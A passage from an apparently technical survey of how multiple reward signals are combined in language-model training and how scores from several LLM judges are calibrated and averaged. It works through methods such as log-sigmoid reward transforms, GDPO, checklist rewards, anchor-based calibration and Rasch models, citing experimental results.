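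| | Chance of being good on each property | Sum of raw rewards, relative to the references | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 0.90 and 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven response | 0.45 and 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them favours neither response. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so training on the transformed rewards favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.45, or 1.8.

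This puts the rewards on a common scale, since each becomes the logarithm of a probability. But it needs two assumptions that Bradley–Terry fitting does not supply. One is that, for a given response, judgements on the different properties are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities. This assumption hardly matters in the example, because whatever the dependence, the balanced response has a probability between 0.80 and 0.90 of being good on both properties, and the uneven one has a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. It matters much more for middling responses. If a response has a 0.5 chance of being good on each property, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

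The choice of reference response matters more, because it works like a weight. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so an extra point of reward raises the transformed score at a rate of 0.5 for a response that beats the reference half the time, but only 0.1 for one that beats it nine times in ten. Picking a weak reference for helpfulness therefore makes training concentrate on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues note this effect and use it. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a weighted sum of raw rewards worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, so for their own method they raised the helpfulness reference from the median of the original model's responses to the 75th percentile. The choice of reference now sets the tradeoff between the two aims, in a form that at least has a meaning people can discuss.

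In the experiments, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum at every level of drift from the original model. Success was measured as the share of responses above the original model's median on both properties. This is close to the goal built into the formula, so the result confirms that the method works as intended but not that the goal is the right one. A test with helpfulness alone is more informative about scales. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw rewards without subtracting a reference gave worse results than ordinary training, because the curve then bends at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

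Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a similar curve from economics. Each point of reward counts at a fixed and possibly higher rate below a threshold, and further points count less and less above it. They applied the curve only to the harmlessness reward and, after searching over settings, chose a threshold of zero, double weight below it and a logarithm above it. An LLM judge found the new model's responses less harmful than those of a model trained on the plain sum in 75 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, with no loss of helpfulness.

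The same threshold, zero for every prompt, failed in Wang and colleagues' test. The two results may still be compatible, because a trained model's offsets can contain information about quality, and a search over settings can find a curve that suits one reward model. There is little reason to expect the same threshold to suit another model.

### Standardising each reward before adding

GRPO, the training method mentioned earlier, standardises rewards across several responses to the same prompt. When each response gets more than one reward, the common practice is to add them up to a total s_j for response j and then standardise the totals:

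$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{sd}(s)}$$

The result A_j is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this procedure loses information. Suppose there are two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The first earns nothing. If the second earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. Training therefore responds no more strongly to meeting both requirements than to meeting one.

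Their method, which researchers at NVIDIA published in January 2026, standardises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{sd}(r_k)}$$

where w_k is the weight of reward k. A final step standardises these sums over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. In the example, a second response with only one point still gets 0.71, because the reward on which both responses score zero contributes nothing. With both points it gets 0.71 twice, or 1.41.

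Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can distinguish responses with equal totals, such as three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. This example fails when the rewards are weighted equally, because the second reward is one minus the first, so the standardised scores are exact opposites and cancel. GDPO does generally produce more distinct advantages, as the paper shows by counting them.

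The table gives some of the paper's results. The first two rows are averages over five runs that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to call software tools. Training rewarded correct calls and correct format. For the other rows, training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), and the test was AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
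|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct tool calls | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every row of the table. On AIME, though, the length limit still lowered accuracy below its level before training under both methods. In the tool-calling task, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so a plain sum gives correctness six times the range. GDPO removes that difference, which changes the relative weights of the two rewards, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the finer advantages.

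A third option is to subtract the mean of the totals without dividing by their standard deviation. This would distinguish a total of one point from a total of two and keep the developer's relative weighting of the rewards, but it can make training unstable. In the tool-calling task, it produced 0 per cent correct format. Ordinary GRPO starts from the same totals and reached 76.3 per cent, so the weighting alone cannot explain the failure.

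### What equal variance assumes

Standardising the rewards makes one standard deviation count equally on each of them. This is variance voting, with the sampled responses as the options. If there are only two responses, a gap of 0.01 on one reward cancels an opposite gap of 5 on another, even when the smaller gap is only noise.

Rewards of 0 or 1 have the same problem, because their variance depends on how many responses pass. For example, suppose eight of 16 responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and 15 are within the length limit. The one that is too long is correct. The developer gives correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1, intending a long correct answer to beat a short wrong one.

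| | Weighted gap in raw points | Standard deviation | Weighted gap after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rather than wrong | 2 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Short enough rather than too long | 1 | 0.24 | 4.13 |

After standardising, the short wrong answers have a slightly higher advantage than the long correct one, because the gap for length is 4.13 and the weighted gap for correctness is 4.00. If four responses had been too long instead of one, the gap for length would have been only 2.31, and the long correct answer would have come out ahead. The weights in the formula stay at 2 and 1, but their effect changes with every group of responses. A requirement that nearly all responses meet counts most against the few that fail it.

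Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights on rewards can have less effect than expected. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a weight of 1 on correctness and progressively lower weights on length. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, under both GRPO and GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learns to do that first whatever the weights. GRPO showed the same pattern even though it does not standardise the rewards separately, so the difference in difficulty must be at least part of the reason.

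Granting the length reward only to correct answers did work. A wrong answer then scores 0, a long correct one 1, and a short correct one 1 plus the weight on length. This order is the same for every positive weight, and also after standardising, so the developer no longer needs an exchange rate to put correctness first. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent before training, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers. The method needs a clear pass mark for the more important reward, which is easy to find in mathematics but harder for something like helpfulness.

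### Checklists, gates and vetoes

Image generation often combines a preference reward with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turns each request for an image into a series of yes-or-no questions and rewards the share of "yes" answers. It also uses a Bradley–Terry reward for attractiveness. The two rewards vary by very different amounts, so if they were simply added, the one that varies more within a group would largely determine the result. Training the image model FLUX.1-dev on both rewards with GDPO raised its checklist score by 10.5 per cent and its preference score by 3.5 per cent. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other.

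A checklist also gives some parts of a request more weight than others. If the answer to "Is there a dog?" is no, the method answers no to every question that depends on it, such as whether the dog is brown. Some questions in the paper's test set have ten direct dependants, and a typical prompt has about thirty questions, so getting one such detail wrong could lose a third of the score. How much each part of a request counts therefore depends on the questions the language model writes.

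*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) combines three rewards. One is a Bradley–Terry model fitted to about 5 million human votes, and the others are checklists of what an image should contain and what it should leave out. The system standardises each reward over the current batch, then adds them with a weight of 1 each. A gate switches off the checklist of what to leave out unless the user's request is strict, because someone who asks for "a country road" may welcome an added figure. A veto cancels any positive preference score if a detector finds a flaw that the preference model is known to reward, such as garbled text.

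The veto avoids one exchange rate, because nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for garbled text. But its effect depends on where zero lies. The system subtracts the batch average from each preference score, so when a batch contains several prompts, an offset shared by all images for one prompt can push a flawed image above or below zero. The veto removes the image's score if it is positive and changes nothing if it is negative. Subtracting the average for each prompt instead would remove the effect of this offset.

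On Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between images, the system raised FLUX.2-dev from 1133 to 1202 points. It raised Ideogram-4 from 1204 to 1224, a gain not much larger than the 13-point margin of error. Because the system also combines new data, checklists, gates, vetoes and an average of several trained models, we can't tell from these gains whether equal variance was a good exchange rate between the reward models.

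### When equal units make the ranking worse

Rubrics for text allow a cleaner test, because researchers can specify that every criterion counts the same and that the best response is the one that meets the most criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an LLM judge that scores each criterion as the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". The paper defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one the same distance below, even though the formula weights them equally.

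Rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion's scores so that meeting it always added one point. The share of groups in the correct order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. The rescaling used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have.

Dividing a score by its gain also divides its noise. Suppose the scores for two criteria both have noise of 2 points, but one has a gain of 20 and the other a gain of 4. After rescaling, both gains are 1, but the noise is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The judge is less able to tell whether a response meets the second criterion, yet rescaling gives that score more weight in the sum. The shared unit makes the sum meaningful but not necessarily accurate. An estimate of how many criteria a response meets should give less weight to less informative scores, much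 as the raw sum happened to do.

Unequal gains still caused errors. Raw scores ordered 99.0 per cent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4 per cent when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit the gaps instead of equalising them. For each group of responses, they split all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, take the median of each, and move any score outside these two values to the nearer one. No criterion can then add more than the distance between the medians. The table shows how often this method and three simpler ones put a group in exactly the right order.

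| Scores that the reward averages | Mistral-7B, first dataset | Mistral-7B, second dataset | Qwen3.6-27B, first dataset | Qwen3.6-27B, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probability of yes | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Clipped | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Reducing each score to yes or no gave every criterion the same range, but it created many ties and did by far the worst. Clipping did best, though on three of the four tests it beat the raw scores by less than 2 percentage points. Replacing Mistral-7B with the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B improved the raw scores by 10 points on the first dataset and 22 on the second. Clipping made a larger difference in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before GRPO, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped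 ones.

Clipping assumes that levels are comparable across criteria, since it applies the same two limits to every criterion. It also sets those limits from the group of responses, so adding a response can change the order of two others. The importance weights that came with the first dataset did not reliably improve on equal weights. In ten tests across five scoring methods and two judges, they produced more correct rankings in four, fewer in four and the same number in two. A weight multiplies the gain of the judge's scores, so a criterion marked as twice as important may count four times as much as the others, or no more than they do.

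## Averaging and calibrating LLM judges

Developers also average the scores of several LLM judges. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made an early case for such panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, was less affected by any single model's bias, and cost less than a seventh as much.

The members of a reward-model ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, so their scores have roughly the same unit. LLM judges lack this shared training. They come from different companies, and each converts its assessments into scores differently.

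### Severity, spread, clustering and drift

Suppose two judges score responses A and B out of 10. The table starts from one set of scores and then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Judge 1 on A and B | Judge 2 on A and B | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 6 | 6 and 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Severity: judge 2 gives 3 points less | 8 and 6 | 3 and 4 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Spread: judge 2's gap is three times as wide | 8 and 6 | 5 and 8 | 6.5 | 7 |
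| Clustering: judge 1 gives every decent answer an 8 | 8 and 8 | 6 and 7 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Drift: an update makes judge 2 stricter by 3 points after it scores B but before it scores A | 8 and 6 | 3 and 7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

A wins with the original scores and when judge 2 becomes more severe. B wins in the other three cases, although neither judge's assessment of the responses has changed.

Each judge has its own constant severity, which cancels when the same judges score every response but not when different judges score different responses. Suppose three judges would rate responses A and B equally, but their severity lowers every score by 0, 1 and 3 points respectively. If judges 1 and 2 score A while judges 2 and 3 score B, A's average is 1.5 points higher.

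Some systems choose judges separately for each response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, predict which of ten judges will agree with human experts about a given text, then average the scores of the most promising ones, weighted by predicted reliability. Differences in the judges' strictness may then not cancel out when responses are compared. The selection limits this problem because it tends to exclude judges whose scores are far from the experts'. But even if the same two judges score every response and one is 2 points stricter, changing their weights from 60 and 40 per cent to 40 and 60 moves the average by 0.4 points.

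### How much severity varies

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the severity of twelve LLM judges from four providers. Each judge scored the same 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which marks essays from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them. Yet all the judges correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. The table shows five of the judges.

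| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Correlation doesn't measure how severely a judge scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A developer who chose the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, whose scores averaged 147 points below the human ones.

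The human scores came from websites that correct students' practice essays, so they may be too high or too low. That would change how severe each judge looks but not the 219-point gap between judges. Sunkavalli also had judges mark 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each scored. The two people's averages differed by about 1 per cent of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent. The gap would be wider with 11 judges than with two people anyway, but the standard deviation of the judges' averages was also 8 to 15 times the one estimated from the two people.

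A judge's severity also depends on the task. Asking for one overall score instead of five partial ones shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Rewording the English instructions changed the judges' order of severity, but rewording the Portuguese ones barely did. A correction measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

It may even be wrong within a task. On the Brazilian essays, the judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this pattern arises because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people marked too harshly, so almost any other judge would score them higher. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. The judges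 still favoured weak essays over strong ones on two of the four essay tasks, but they showed no such pattern on the third and the opposite pattern on the fourth.

### High scores, ties and favourite numbers

LLM judges often use only a small part of their scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Judges saw one response at a time and scored it ten times. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. Scores also varied across the ten attempts, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common score in only 70 to 80 per cent of them.

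Crowding near the top produces ties. The next table compares two judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences, which the study used as its reference.

| Judge and scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
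| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With the longer scale, most of the additional distinctions Llama made between responses agreed with GPT-4's. InternLM gained as many wrong orderings as right ones, so its extra grades added almost only noise. In a panel, when one judge gives two responses the same score, the other judges' scores determine which response ranks higher.

Girrbach and colleagues reduce ties by using the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. If p(n) is the probability of score n, the new score is

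$$\sum_n n\,p(n)$$

When each score is weighted by its probability, a judge that puts 60 per cent on 4 and 40 per cent on 5 gives 4.4, and one that puts 90 per cent on 4 and 10 per cent on 5 gives 4.1, though both would most often have answered 4. On benchmarks of paired responses, this weighting raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary scores out of 10. However, the formula treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to every other step.

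The numbers on a scale influence where scores cluster. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, attribute the largest score changes on the shifted scales described earlier to judges favouring certain numbers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 78.9 per cent of answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5 per cent. Converted to a range of 0 to 100, a 5 becomes 100 but a 7.0 becomes only 80. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 changed the converted scores much less, because the judge often chose 2.0, which is close to the top.

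Few developers would ask for scores between 6.2 and 7.2, but switching between ordinary scales also changes scores. Replacing a 0 to 5 scale with 0 to 100 changed 5 per cent of scores on a mathematics benchmark by more than 10 points out of 100, and 24 per cent on the instruction-following test IFEval. Telling the judge to give the scale's maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced such changes. With the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the share of scores that changed by more than 10 points fell from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent in mathematics, where the judge can tell when an answer is fully correct. On the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent.

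### When the judge is replaced

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, four of them successive versions from one model family. The newer judge gave higher scores in two pairs and lower scores in three. The largest shifts were −133 points, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and +125 points, from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would have appeared 0.74 standard deviations worse.

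The remedy is to have the old and new versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100. This check requires no human scores, but the old version must still be available, and one provider withdrew access to an older model during the study.

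### Matching judge scores to human scores

To calibrate a judge, developers collect anchors, which are items that people have already scored, and have the judge score them too. They then fit a function g that turns a judge's score into an estimate of a human one. The simplest version subtracts the judge's average severity. Mean and variance matching also corrects the spread:

$$g(j) = m_H + \frac{s_H}{s_J}\,(j - m_J)$$

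Here m_H and s_H are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and m_J and s_J are those of the judge's scores. If the judge's scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the human scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a judge score of 8.5 becomes 7.5. The method assumes that the two sets of scores differ only in mean and standard deviation, and that new items resemble the anchors. It is like standardising rewards, except that the reference set stays fixed and the target scale comes from human scores.

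Ordinary linear regression, which finds the straight line with the smallest squared error, multiplies the slope from mean and variance matching by the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the same 8.5 becomes 6.75, which is closer to the average because the judge is often wrong. In a panel, mean and variance matching gives all judges the same spread and so equal influence, however accurate they are. Regression gives a judge with half the correlation of another half as much influence.

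Isotonic regression finds the function, not necessarily a straight line, that best fits the human scores without ever falling as the judge's score rises. Suppose equal numbers of anchors have judge scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, and their average human scores are 4, 6, 5 and 8. The averages for 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and maps both scores to 5.5, while 6 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 8. The method assumes only that a higher judge score never means a lower human score on average, but merging creates ties.

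Quantile matching uses positions in the two distributions. If 40 per cent of the judge's scores are 8 or lower, an 8 becomes the human score that 40 per cent of human scores do not exceed. In symbols,

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

where F_J and F_H give the share of judge and human scores at or below a given value. The method takes only the ranking from the judge. The rest comes from the assumption that the two distributions should coincide.

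Quantile matching and mean and variance matching both ignore which human score belongs to which item. Shuffling the human scores among the anchors would produce the same function. Even a judge that scored at random could therefore match the human distribution after calibration, so agreement between distributions is no evidence that a judge is accurate.

### Two goals that conflict

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) calibrated judges that scored recorded conversations between strangers. The human scores came from surveys in which the speakers rated their own conversation. The table shows the average distance between the calibrated and human score distributions on new conversations, measured by how far the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

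| Method | 8 random anchors | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Matching the minimum and maximum | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Linear regression | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mean and variance matching | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Line chosen to minimise the distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Matching the minimum and maximum did worse than no calibration, probably because it relies on the two most extreme scores in the sample. Regression did badly because no judge's rank correlation with the human scores exceeded 0.32, so the best predictions all lie near the average and their distribution is too narrow.

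The order was different on Sunkavalli's essays, where the measure was the typical error for a single essay. With 100 anchors, the error fell from 191 points without calibration to 160 after correcting the average, 154 with a linear function and 178 with quantile matching. Sunkavalli attributes the quantile matching result to overfitting, but the correlation alone could explain it. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them was about 0.515. The best linear function then has an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154 points. A linear function that gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores, as quantile matching does, has an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177.

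A developer therefore has to choose between regression and matching the distributions. Regression gives the best estimate of one essay's score, but it makes high and low scores too rare, so it undercounts the essays above a high pass mark. Matching the distributions gets that count about right but makes larger errors on individual essays.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found a smaller conflict on five datasets with five-point scales. Quantile matching reduced the average absolute error by 31 per cent, almost as much as the best method tested, and brought the distributions closer together than nearly all the other methods did. Absolute error gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does, which may help explain the difference from the essay results. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration, as expected,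 because a function that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two responses.

### How many anchors are enough

Recommendations range from about 30 to 200 anchors. Züfle and colleagues chose 32. Sunkavalli found that correcting the average with 10, 30 and 100 anchors left errors of 167, 162 and 160 points per essay. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, the error was about 9 per cent above the lowest in the same run when they stopped at 100 anchors, and 5 to 6 per cent above it at 200.

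Comparing averages takes more anchors than these figures suggest. If the difference between a judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of about 160 points, the estimate of the judge's severity has a standard error of 160/√n, where n is the number of anchors. This is 29 points with 30 anchors and 16 with 100. For a single essay, that hardly matters next to an error of 160 points. But it shifts every essay's score in the same direction, so averaging over thousands of essays doesn't remove it. Someone comparing groups of essays scored by different judges may need hundreds of anchors.

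Pass marks also require well-calibrated scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from the strictest of the cheap judges. Correcting that judge's average with 100 anchors reduced this to 10 per cent, but the judge then passed another 16 per cent that should have failed.

More flexible calibration needs more data. One could calibrate a whole panel with a table of the average human score for each combination of the judges' answers, but seven judges with five grades each have 78,125 possible combinations. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares such tables with simpler methods, such as weighted averages, at several sizes of anchor set on four benchmarks. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those the difference was larger than chance would explain.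 Tables did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges, if there were enough anchors to cover the combinations.

The anchors must also suit the task. None of the methods Subasic and colleagues tried worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own scoring criteria, so one function had to fit many different relations between judge and human scores.

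### Models with a term for each rater

Fitting one function to all the human scores ignores differences between the people who gave them. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, model each person separately. Their method asks an LLM nine questions about a conversation, such as whether it is concise and cites good sources, and records the probability of every possible answer. A small neural network then predicts the score that a particular annotator would give. In each layer, the network adds a set of weights W^a for annotator a to a set W that all annotators share:

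$$z = \sigma\big((W + W^a)\,x\big)$$

Here x is the layer's input and z is its output. The method assumes that annotators are similar enough to share W, that each has scored enough examples to estimate W^a, and that they will apply the same standards to new conversations.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings from 24 annotators, then tested it on 223 real conversations rated on a scale from 1 to 4. Its typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.90 for the LLM's own score and 0.82 for always predicting the average. Without the personal weights, the error rose to 0.60.

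Another test helps separate how people use numbers from what they value. Hashemi and colleagues gave the network each annotator's own answers to the eight detailed questions and asked it to predict the overall score. Without personal weights, the error was 0.389. A separate isotonic regression for each annotator, which changes only how that person's opinions become numbers, reduced it to 0.302, and full personal weights reduced it to 0.289. By this measure, the annotators differed mostly in how they used the scale. However, rescaling raised the correlation only from 0.58 to 0.65, half of the improvement from full personal weights, which reached 0.72, so the annotators also differed in how much importance they gave each quality.

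Educational testing has a simpler approach, the many-facet Rasch model, in which the raters can be people or LLMs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries. For neighbouring grades k and k − 1, it assumes that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = \theta_i - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

where θ_i is the quality of summary i, α_j the severity of rater j, δ_d the difficulty of scoring well on criterion d, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching grade k. Suppose the odds that a rater gives a 4 rather than a 3 are two to one. A rater who is one unit more severe has odds lower by a factor of e, or about 0.74 to one.

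The model can compare responses that different judges scored, as long as a chain of shared responses connects the judges. If judge 1 scores A and C while judge 2 scores B and C, their scores for C indicate how much the judges differ in severity, which makes A and B comparable. Developers need human scores only to tie the results to a human scale.

The model assumes that each rater is equally severe on good and bad work and on every criterion, and that all raters spread their scores equally widely. These are strong assumptions, and the essay data in Sunkavalli's study violated them on some tasks, so Sunkavalli checked the study's conclusions against plain averages.

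Sachdeva and Boudol (*Rating the Raters*, 2026) treat a bad fit as information about the judges. They had nine LLMs answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The resulting scale ranked the comments much as a scale fitted to human ratings did (rank correlation 0.92), but the LLMs had a much higher threshold than people for the most extreme questions.

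The grades also did not always form a proper scale. Each higher grade should be harder to reach than the one below, so τ_k should increase with k, but it showed no consistent increase for dehumanisation, violence or genocide. Judges can still agree well on which grade to give in such cases, as the LLMs did on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76.

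### How survey researchers handle scale use

Surveys of people's health and happiness have the same problem. If one person rates their health 3 out of 5 and another rates theirs 4, the second may be healthier or may just have a lower standard for a 4. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues published a remedy called anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate both themselves and the same imaginary person, described in a short passage. If the first respondent gives the imaginary person a 2 and the second gives a 5, the first is healthier than the imaginary person and the second is less healthy, so the corrected order reverses the raw one. King and colleagues found such a reversal when Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but ranked lower after the correction.

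The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary person, and that everyone understands the description as showing the same level of health or influence. In 2023, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues used a related method for well-being surveys, with calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in scale use related to demographics, and correcting for these differences changed some results.

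A fixed set of anchors for LLM judges works like a set of survey vignettes and needs similar assumptions. A judge that had memorised the anchors from its training data might score them differently from new responses. If two judges use different criteria for a good answer, a gap between their anchor scores may reflect those criteria as well as how they use the scale. Judges have a practical advantage over survey respondents, since a developer can ask every judge to score hundreds of anchors several times.

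### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration copies any bias in the anchors. If annotators give long answers an undeserved extra point, a judge calibrated to their scores will do the same, and checking it against new scores from those annotators won't reveal the bias.

A common scale also does not make judges competent. Züfle and colleagues applied their calibration to phone calls in which people or AI systems helped a caller book or change a flight. The average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29, so the judges appeared to agree on the scale. But when asked in which of two calls the task was handled better, most judges did no better than a rule that always picks the shorter call, which was right 65 per cent of the time. People agreed with one another 84 per cent of the time.

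Averaging over a panel helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

As k grows, the variance of the panel's average score approaches ρσ², not zero. The panel is therefore equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, and never to more than 1/ρ.

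Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly LLM judges' errors are correlated, using nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with independent errors. On a second dataset, the best member was right 84.2 per cent of the time and the panel 77.7 per cent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when they could use the correct answers.

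This does not contradict Verga and colleagues, who compared a panel of small models with a single large judge outside the panel. A developer also needs human labels to know which panel member is best. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel.

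Some of the errors in Kohli's count may be reasonable minority opinions. If 60 per cent of people choose one label and 30 per cent another, a judge that picks the second counts as wrong although many people agree with it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) therefore compares the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. On three tasks, the panel of 32 judges matched the human shares only about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By a separate measure, the judges' departures from the human shares were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. The judges on a panel can therefore vary a fair amount while their average stays far from human opinion.

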